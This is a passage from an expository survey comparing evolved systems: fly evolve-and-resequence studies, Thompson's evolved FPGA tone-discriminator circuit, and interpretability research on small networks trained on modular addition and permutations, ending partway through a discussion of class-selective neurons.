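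For strongly selected variants, dividing the same number of flies among more populations worked better than keeping a few large ones. In both sets of simulations, however, a favoured variant had the same advantage in every population. If the founders have redundant variants, as the *D. simulans* experiment suggests, that assumption is wrong and the real chance of success is lower.

### Selecting the same variants a second time

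When populations adapt through different variants, adding more replicates may not confirm a signal that appeared in only one of them. Burny, Nolte and colleagues (2020), in *Secondary Evolve and Resequencing*, repeated the selection instead. They mixed an evolved population with flies from the ancestral stock to make the candidate variants less common, then returned the mixture to the same conditions. If selection had favoured a variant, that variant should become more common again.

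They tested this on a region of about 1.6 million DNA letters in *D. simulans* populations that had lived at 23 °C for 70 generations. One set of SNPs had risen strongly in frequency in the first of three populations. A different set in the same region had risen more weakly in the other two, and in one of these no single SNP had passed the significance threshold. They diluted this population and the first with ancestral flies, then divided the mixtures into five new populations.

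Over another 30 generations, or about 14 months, both sets rose again, the first from an average frequency of 0.52 to 0.98 and the second from 0.31 to 0.73. The strength of selection was also similar to before. For the first set, the selection coefficient was 0.26 in the original experiment and 0.26 and 0.27 in the repeats. For the second, it was 0.09 originally and 0.08, 0.09 and 0.12 in the repeats. Simulated drift did not produce such changes. In each population, the set that had not risen the first time mostly did not rise the second time either.

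The repeat therefore confirmed a weak signal that researchers would have discarded under the usual rule. Such a repeat could still fail for a variant whose benefit depends on other variants, because adding ancestral flies also changes how common those are. It also could not separate the favoured variant from its hitchhikers. The researchers had hoped that more generations of recombination would narrow the region, but the signal became broader. They still do not know whether the two sets of SNPs mark two versions of the same gene or two different genes. To find out, they would have to test individual genes, as the aggression researchers did with their mutants.

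## An electronic circuit designed by artificial evolution

Electronic circuits are much easier to analyse than fly genomes, in which researchers often cannot separate a favoured variant from its neighbours on the chromosome. A researcher can switch off a single component of a circuit, measure the effect within seconds and reload an exact copy of a saved ancestor. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to produce a circuit that distinguishes two tones. He and his colleague Paul Layzell then spent months studying it and worked out most of the mechanism, but not how the circuit measures time.

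### Evolution on a real chip

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each connected to its four neighbours. A cell combines its inputs by a simple logical rule, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". It can send the result to any neighbour, or pass one neighbour's signal straight to another. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, determined what the cells did and how they were connected.

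The circuit had to produce a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves, which switch between a high and a low voltage and spend equal time at each. At 1 kHz each high stretch lasts 500 microseconds, and at 10 kHz it lasts 50. An engineer would normally time these stretches with a clock signal or with components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal that passed once through all 100 cells would take less than

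100 × 5 = 500 nanoseconds

or a hundredth of the shorter stretch. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output voltage. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

F = |k₁A₁ − k₂A₁₀|

where A₁ is the output voltage added up over the five 1 kHz bursts, A₁₀ is the same for the 10 kHz bursts, and k₁ and k₂ are two nearly equal constants. Thompson adjusted the constants so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. In earlier attempts he had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those attempts failed. Evolution needed a score that rewarded very small improvements.

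The best string in each generation passed unchanged into the next. The other 49 were made by choosing parents by rank, mixing their strings in pairs, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. Testing took about five seconds per circuit, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one was basically copying the input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone and mostly low for the 10 kHz tone. By generation 2,800, it was the other way round. Either pattern could earn the same score. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

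### Dependence on the chip and the temperature

The circuit is famous for depending on the conditions in which it evolved, but some retellings exaggerate this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, says it worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab". Thompson's measurements show a more gradual effect. The chip's temperature had varied by about 5 °C either side of 31 °C during the experiment, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 31 °C its output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, and both tones were well outside the range between those frequencies.

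Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Heating raised the boundary between "high" and "low" tones, and cooling lowered it. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. This is expected of a circuit with no clock, because the electrical properties that set its timing change with temperature.

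The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different corner of the original chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. But another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had a perfect circuit again. The population evidently already contained some variation that suited slightly different silicon. Thompson had selected circuits only for telling two tones apart on one corner of one chip, at the temperatures of one laboratory, so selection had not favoured circuits that also worked elsewhere.

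### Switching off the cells

Thompson first traced every path through the final circuit that could reach the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. He then ran a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1 and measured the score. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. In the end 32 cells remained unclamped, and the other 68 could all be clamped at once without affecting the behaviour.

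The automatic search missed several cells in the top left corner because clamping any one of them lowered the score too little for the program to detect. Clamping all of them had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to see the occasional spikes. Testing genes one at a time could miss small effects in the same way.

Some of the 32 cells had no connection through which they could influence the output. They became known as the grey cells because Thompson shaded them grey in his diagram. Clamping one in the top left corner caused occasional unwanted pulses or a short delay. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result and only two working connections passed through it. Thompson suspected an interaction with neighbouring components, perhaps through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic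 coupling.

### A circuit that times pulses while nothing happens

Thompson and Layzell next redrew the working cells as a logic diagram, temporarily assuming that each behaved like an ordinary logic gate. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with several feedback loops, in which a cell's output eventually affects its own input. A loop can keep a signal circulating, so the loops were the obvious place to look for a timer.

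The diagram was evidence against this idea. In some gates, one input alone can determine the output. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever either input is 1. When the tone goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in parts A and B, and the outputs of all the gates in those parts are fixed within 20 nanoseconds. Only part C, which supplies the circuit's output, still has a closed loop, and a signal takes about 9 nanoseconds to go round it.

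The researchers then replaced the continuous tones with single pulses. The circuit had not been selected for any response to single pulses, but its output went high after a short pulse and stayed high after further short pulses. One long pulse returned it to low. Each change came within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, however long the gaps between pulses were.

The circuit therefore times high pulses, and it can tell the tones apart because a square wave's high pulses get shorter as its frequency rises. A signal that repeats 1,000 times a second but is high for only 50 microseconds each time should then produce the same response as the 10 kHz tone. The label "tone discriminator", like "maze-bright", is broader than the test justified.

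The pulse experiments also made the mechanism harder to understand. Parts A and B stop changing 20 nanoseconds into a pulse, which is 0.04 per cent of the shorter pulse's length. The output, taken from the loop in part C, is also steady. Yet the circuit responds as soon as the pulse ends, and its response depends on how long the pulse lasted.

Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways. The chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change, fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals one at a time to an external pin and saw no activity there. The rerouting sometimes changed or destroyed the behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked. To catch pulses too brief to show up at the pin, they built a detector from two spare cells, and it detected none.

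Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, had already noted that test equipment can reach only a small region of such chips, and built a test platform for research on evolved hardware. The researchers studying the tone circuit tried to avoid this problem by reproducing the circuit outside the chip. They simulated it with many different time delays and stray capacitances (small amounts of charge stored unintentionally by wires and components), but the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones. They then rebuilt it from separate chips, imitating the original gates and their relative delays, but this also failed. The failures showed that the logic diagram, even with approximate delays, left out something essential. By contrast, a hand-built version of the curve detector in InceptionV1 had behaved much like the original.

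### The first ancestor that responded to frequency

Thompson and Layzell then went back to the first circuit in the run to respond to frequency, as the citrate researchers went back to frozen bacteria and interpretability researchers go back to checkpoints. The circuit's output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency.

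The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that its logical rule ignored. These changes made no difference to the logic, but they produced the first sensitivity to pulse length. This is good evidence that the timing depends on the physical chip and not on the logic. The mutations also left the feedback loops unchanged, which is further evidence against pulses circulating in them.

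The ancestor's simpler behaviour helped the researchers interpret the final circuit. Its part A also begins to oscillate in one of two ways when a pulse ends. Parts B and C use this difference during about the first 100 nanoseconds to set the output high or low. The loop in part C then holds the output there while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this stage in simulation.

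It also explained the grey cells. The delays on the connections from part A to parts B and C have to be just right, and every grey cell is on or next to one of these connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells. The grey cells therefore fine-tuned the delays and were not a hidden timer. The simulation does not show how a neighbouring cell physically alters a delay, so Thompson's earlier suggestions about wiring and coupling could still be right.

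The remaining gap is between the start of the pulse and the start of the oscillation. Something on the chip must change slowly during the pulse and leave part A in a different starting state after 500 microseconds than after 50. Thompson and Layzell ruled out:

- signals circulating in the loops, and slow rhythms produced by two fast oscillations drifting in and out of step
- metastability, in which a gate hovers for a time between 0 and 1
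- heat, in case the circuit was timing how quickly its own components warmed up

Their best guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they had no direct evidence. In a later review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley still describe some of the circuit's mechanisms as not completely understood.

### Parts without separate jobs

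Engineers make a circuit understandable by dividing it into parts with separate functions and limiting how the parts affect one another. Thompson's score gave no advantage to circuits built this way. In one of his earlier experiments, he evolved an oscillator in simulation. Gordon and Bentley report that an algorithm that searches for clusters of connected components found no significant modules in it.

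The tone discriminator can be partly divided by function. Part A oscillates, and parts B and C turn the oscillation into a steady output, but part C also holds the previous output and interacts with parts A and B while they determine the next one. The diagram has no component that serves as the timer. If clamping cells in part A destroyed the behaviour, that would show that those cells are necessary, but not what stores the length of the pulse.

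Evolution can produce a system that meets a specification even though nobody understands how or why it computes anything. *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* (Sekanina, 2005) argues that such a system therefore cannot count as a computing mechanism. Thompson and Layzell took the more practical view that when no one can say what every part does, a researcher can still ask precise questions about how the whole system behaves and answer some of them.

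### Answering a safety question with part of the mechanism

The question that mattered most to an engineer was whether the circuit would go on working. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently because of their own internal dynamics, with no change in their surroundings. Evolution is poor at weeding out such faults because its tests are short. If a circuit misbehaved for a moment once a day, the chance of catching the fault in a given five-second test would be about

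5 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 0.006 per cent

Thompson and Layzell argued that long-term faults of this kind were very unlikely in the tone discriminator. Every time the input goes high, the circuit returns to a stable logic state within nanoseconds. With a 1 kHz input, an irregularity that began in the loops of part A or B would have at most 500 microseconds to grow before the next pulse cleared it. The argument does not require knowing how the circuit measures the pulse, and it applies to periods far longer than anyone could test.

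However, the reset applies to the logic state, and the researchers had shown that the chip stores the pulse length somewhere else. If the unknown store is a slowly changing charge, some of it might survive from one pulse to the next and build up over hours. In the pulse experiments, the circuit judged a pulse correctly even when only 200 nanoseconds separated it from its neighbours, and one long pulse was enough to reverse the effect of several short ones. These results make a large carry-over unlikely over a few pulses, but they are little evidence against a very slow drift. Someone could test for drift by running the circuit for weeks and checking whether the boundary between short and long pulses moves.

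The loop in part C also keeps its previous value during a pulse, so the reset does not erase everything even at the level of logic. This matters less, because the circuit replaces that value as soon as the pulse ends. A longer silence is a more serious exception, because no reset occurs while the input stays low, and part A can keep oscillating until the silence ends. Thompson left no gaps between the test tones, so selection had not covered this case either.

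The reset also does not protect the circuit from changes in its surroundings. Heating the chip to 43 °C caused errors even though the resets continued, and ageing components or a different supply voltage might do the same. Knowing part of the mechanism gives engineers good reason to rule out one kind of failure, in which erratic behaviour grows within the loops while the tones continue, but they would have to test for the others separately.

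### Later circuits

Thompson next changed what he selected for. According to Gordon and Bentley, he took the final population and evolved it further on five chips, kept at the limits of a range of conditions that included temperature and supply voltage. A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a related experiment in which the circuits also had access to an optional 6 MHz clock signal. The resulting circuit used the clock. According to Gordon and Bentley, a digital simulation of this circuit behaved exactly like the real one, although it contained many brief signals that designers would normally avoid. The circuit was therefore much easier to study than the original. Because the experiment added both a clock and varied conditions, it does not show which of them moved evolution towards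 a circuit that ordinary digital logic could describe. Either could have helped, since a clock removes the need for a timer made from the chip's physical quirks, and varied conditions penalise circuits that rely on those quirks.

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, found the same sensitivity in circuits evolved to oscillate at chosen frequencies. The results depended on the temperature and on the particular piece of silicon. The circuits also oscillated at a multiple of the target frequency, which the scoring method counted as correct. *Evolution in Materio*, from another group, loosely copied Thompson's task in a different physical material, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator.

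Repeating the original experiment became difficult because Xilinx, the manufacturer, stopped making the chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) that the chip's settings had been unusually well documented, while manufacturers kept the settings of later chips secret. Work could resume only after other engineers had deciphered the settings of a modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

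Whitley and colleagues first loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four iCE40 chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of up to about 6 per cent between nominally identical chips. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and moved it to three others. On two it produced no output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. This circuit was far more fragile than Thompson's, which lost only some of its accuracy when he moved or heated it.

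A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported evolving the tone discriminator again, on an iCE40. The new set-up could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often as previous approaches, which makes it practical to run many replicates and see whether they time pulses in the same way. But the iCE40 has different cells and wiring, so its circuits may not use the same physical effect as Thompson's. Finding out what stored the pulse length in the original would probably require a surviving chip of the discontinued model, preferably the one on which the circuit evolved.

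## Small neural networks trained on modular addition

Interpretability researchers can explain small neural networks that add two numbers modulo a prime more completely than Thompson and Layzell could explain their tone circuit, which did not work when they rebuilt it from its logic diagram. The researchers can replace most of the neurons in such a network with simple formulas and lose almost no performance, but they still disagree about how these networks combine the two numbers.

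Addition modulo 13 keeps only the remainder after division by 13, so 9 + 7 = 16 becomes 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo the prime 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so training favoured small parameters as well as right answers on the training pairs.

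The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network treats each number as a point on a circle. With a modulus of 13, the points are 360 ÷ 13 ≈ 27.7 degrees apart, so 9 is at about 249 degrees and 7 is at about 194. These angles add up to about 443 degrees, which is one full turn plus 83 degrees. That is three steps from zero, so the answer is 3.

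The network works with the cosines and sines of the angles, which it combines by two trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 + 7, the cosine of the sum is (−0.355)(−0.971) − (−0.935)(−0.239) ≈ 0.12 and the sine is about 0.99, which correspond to an angle of 83.1°. The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer, 3, scores 1, only 0.11 more than its neighbours 2 and 4, which score cos 27.7° ≈ 0.89.

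Using several circles increases the correct answer's lead. On a second circle with steps five times as large, 2 and 4 are each 138.5 degrees from 3 and score −0.75. If the network adds the scores from both circles, 3 scores 2 and no other number scores more than 0.69. A circle's step size is called its frequency. The main network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic step.

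### Removing frequencies

The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers replaced the output of 433 of the 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

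They then turned the removal tests into two progress measures and applied them to checkpoints from throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when the network keeps only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when it keeps everything except those frequencies. During the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, so the network was learning its answers without the circles. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose although performance on the training and test pairs barely changed, which indicates that the network increasingly relied on the circles. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers, so the mechanism had formed well before the behaviour changed.

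The researchers could compute these measures only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not forecast when the network would generalise. Barez and colleagues describe a later account, by Varma and others in 2023, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This account correctly predicted that a network can lose its ability to generalise if it trains further on too few examples, and that some networks will generalise only partly.

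Nanda and colleagues also trained four replicates. All four used circles, but one used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing a network's own frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11. Networks that performed equally well had different components, much as the flies adapted to heat through different variants.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. The Clock requires multiplying values from one number by values from the other. A transformer can do this with attention, which mixes information from different parts of the input in proportions that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues fixed those proportions, which removed the easiest way to multiply, but the network still learned to add perfectly modulo 59.

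They called its procedure the Pizza. It averages the two points on the circle, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. In the example with modulus 13, the midpoint for 9 + 7 is at 221.5 degrees. The midpoint for 1 + 2, which also makes 3, is in the opposite direction, at 41.5 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 83.1 degrees, ignoring full turns, which is the angle for 3. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily.

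If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, however, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The two procedures therefore give the possible answers different scores. With w for the angle of one step, the scores from one circle are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

| Sum modulo 13 (all equal 3) | Clock score for 3 | Pizza score for 3 |
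|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 9 + 7 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 11 + 5 | 1 | 0.12 |

The researchers used this difference to tell the procedures apart. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, and in an ordinary transformer it did not. When they isolated a single circle in the first network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. The Clock formula was wrong about this network, but its result might have looked convincing without the Pizza formula's to compare it with. The tests that removed frequencies could not have distinguished the two procedures, because both use the same circles.

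Zhong and colleagues also varied how far attention could depend on the input. Networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock as its influence increased, and wider networks switched later. Some seemed to combine both procedures. Many fitted neither, since only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among deeper ones the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain. (Their threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of these networks may have used slightly distorted circles.)

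The Pizza network contained three further circles that suited the nearly opposite pairs. On their own they gave 16.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.7 per cent for the three main circles. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early to make up for the main circles' weakness and that weight decay later made them unimportant. If so, they are vestigial, but confirming this would require removing them at earlier checkpoints.

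### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks use versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in both the list 3, 10, 17 and so on and the list 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it is 10.

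A prime such as 113 cannot be split into factors like this. But a neuron with a particular frequency is active for answers that are close together on its circle, so it narrows the possibilities in a similar way. Neurons with other frequencies narrow them further until one answer stands out. McCracken and colleagues proved how many randomly chosen frequencies, m, are enough for a modulus n:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

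Here ρ is the required probability of success, and δ is the lead the right answer must have, as a fraction of its maximum score. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

McCracken and colleagues unify the Clock and the Pizza by describing both more generally. They compare their algorithm to a general recipe that programmers can implement in different ways, and they allow that Clock and Pizza circuits may be two implementations of it. Their result is therefore compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings.

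Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that trained networks show this difference. In a true Clock, all pairs of numbers with the same answer should reach the same point on the edge of a circle once attention has combined them. The researchers examined a "Clock" network that Zhong's team had published and found that the points filled a disc, as in a Pizza. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Networks with fixed attention were very similar to those with ordinary attention, and both differed clearly from a design that kept the two numbers separate until the first layer of neurons. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

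There is strong evidence that the two kinds of attention lead to similar computations, though the networks differ in some ways. The differences on the new measures were small but statistically significant. On one of the measures that Zhong's team had designed to separate Clock from Pizza, the average difference was large, though some individual networks overlapped. With ordinary attention, a few neurons also responded to the kind of combined term a Clock requires. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much variation the definition allows. As in the citrate research, the main finding of 2023 has survived, but the account of the mechanism has partly changed. The networks do use circles at a few frequencies, but they probably do not combine the two numbers by exact multiplication.

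### Two mechanisms for combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five cards form another group. Doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as doing a single one. Two teams trained the same kind of network to predict that single rearrangement and proposed different mechanisms.

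*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account of modular addition to networks that combine two permutations. A matrix, or grid of numbers, can represent each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The basic sets of matrices, which cannot be broken into smaller ones, are called irreducible representations. In modular addition they are essentially rotations, one set for each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices of the two permutations, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer.

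In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the scores. Removing the product of the more important one raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.6, worse than guessing. Replacing the relevant neurons' output with the exact entries of the product matrices reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Across 50 replicates, the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general algorithm is universal but that the exact circuits in one network cannot be learned by studying another.

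Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is even or odd. They proposed that the network instead checks many simple conditions, such as whether the two rearrangements together move the card in position 1 to position 5. The first rearrangement moves that card to some intermediate position, and a neuron receives a number that stands for the position, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The second rearrangement moves the card in one particular position to position 5, and the neuron receives the negative of that position's number. If the two positions match, the numbers cancel and the neuron does not activate. Twenty-five such conditions, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify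 the answer. The permutations that meet a given condition form a set called a coset.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing the network. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one permutation should stop them from cancelling, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing both signs should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The neurons normally turn negative totals into zero, so each one outputs nothing for some of the mismatches. When the researchers made negative totals positive instead, the loss fell far below its original value, even though the network had never been trained with this rule. The coset account explains this improvement, and they argue that the matrix account does not.

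Stander and colleagues also argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their own account equally well. For example, they proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with those of the matrix formula. Removing the neurons that matter would damage performance under either account. The teams also disagree about some of the observations. Chughtai and colleagues report recovering the matrices from the network's activity almost exactly, but Stander and colleagues could not find evidence that the network multiplies them.

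Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, looked for an explanation that would cover both sets of results and checked theirs with compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than testing every input. The guarantee is weak if the explanation leaves out something important, so this is a stricter test than a good fit.

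*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that an idealised form of training drives each neuron in a two-layer network towards a single irreducible representation. For modular addition, this explains why a neuron specialises in one frequency. The proof does not settle the dispute about permutations, because Stander and colleagues saw the same specialisation and attributed it to cosets. Researchers still find out which representations a particular run uses only after training, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), which lists predicting them as an open problem.

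### How many explanations pass the same tests

The disputes so far are between a few explanations that people happened to think of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough for a computer to check an enormous number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

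They first ran every possible part of the network with the rest removed. Eighty-five of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons' activity always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even these causal tests could not show which algorithm the network used.

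The count somewhat overstates the problem, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases that could rule out a false interpretation. When the researchers trained networks on several logic tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them down to one.

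Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable when the competing explanations agree about everything a user needs to know, but tests on ordinary inputs may not reveal whether they do. The Clock and Pizza formulas both give the right answer to every sum, but only the Pizza formula predicts that, in a network using one circle with modulus 13, much less noise would spoil 11 + 5 than 9 + 7. An engineer who accepted the Clock formula because it predicted every answer would not know which sums were fragile. Similarly, two accounts of the permutation networks both passed removal tests, and changing how the neurons treat negative totals distinguished between them.

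It is less clear how serious the problem is in large models, where nobody can list every circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests a more limited version of the problem in pre-trained language models from three families. For a given question, the researchers took the group of neurons that an explanation would name and tested every subset of it. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

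## Selective neurons and syntactic attention in trained networks

The extra circles in the Pizza network may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who study only a finished network can easily mistake such a leftover for a working part. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans once saw a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest as a generous host. The bird would behave the same way if it had been tricked, and only an account of how the cuckoo evolved showed that it had been. Saphra calls explanations that ignore such history just-so stories, after tales such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots".

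Training can leave vestigial structures, which once mattered but no longer do, like the human tailbone. It can also leave side effects that never had a function, which biologists call spandrels. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, a later post by Saphra, gives the human chin as a possible example. The post also describes the opposite mistake, which is to dismiss a structure because the finished network can do without it. The network may have needed that structure earlier in training, just as an animal may need webbing for gliding before its descendants can evolve wings.

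Saphra proposes repeating an analysis at several checkpoints, much as Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit that responded to frequency. In an example from her own work, her group had fine-tuned the same text classifier many times and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. The clusters might have been real alternatives, or one might have contained models that were slower to learn. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

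In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she also recommends comparing replicates, because a structure and a behaviour that vary together across many of them are probably linked. In the essay, however, she writes, "Causal claims require interventions!" and points out that biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for them to be exposed. Two sets of experiments on neural networks have intervened in training.

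### Neurons that respond to one class

Networks that classify images usually contain some neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. It is natural to suppose that the network needs these neurons to recognise cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this supposition. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

SI = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂)

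where μ₁ is its average activity for its favourite class and μ₂ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

Earlier researchers had removed (ablated) selective neurons from trained networks, with conflicting results. Some found that this did little harm. Others found that accuracy fell for some classes and rose for others, so total accuracy hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation cannot resolve the question, partly because other neurons may serve as backups. Ablation also removes a neuron from a network that developed with it, so it cannot show whether the network would have learned just as well without selective neurons.

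They therefore changed what training rewarded, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training reduces the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They trained 20 replicates at each setting, using three types of network and two sets of small images, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and CIFAR10 (10 classes).

| Network and images | Usual selectivity | Reduced to | Accuracy |
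|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | About 0.5% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About 1% lower |

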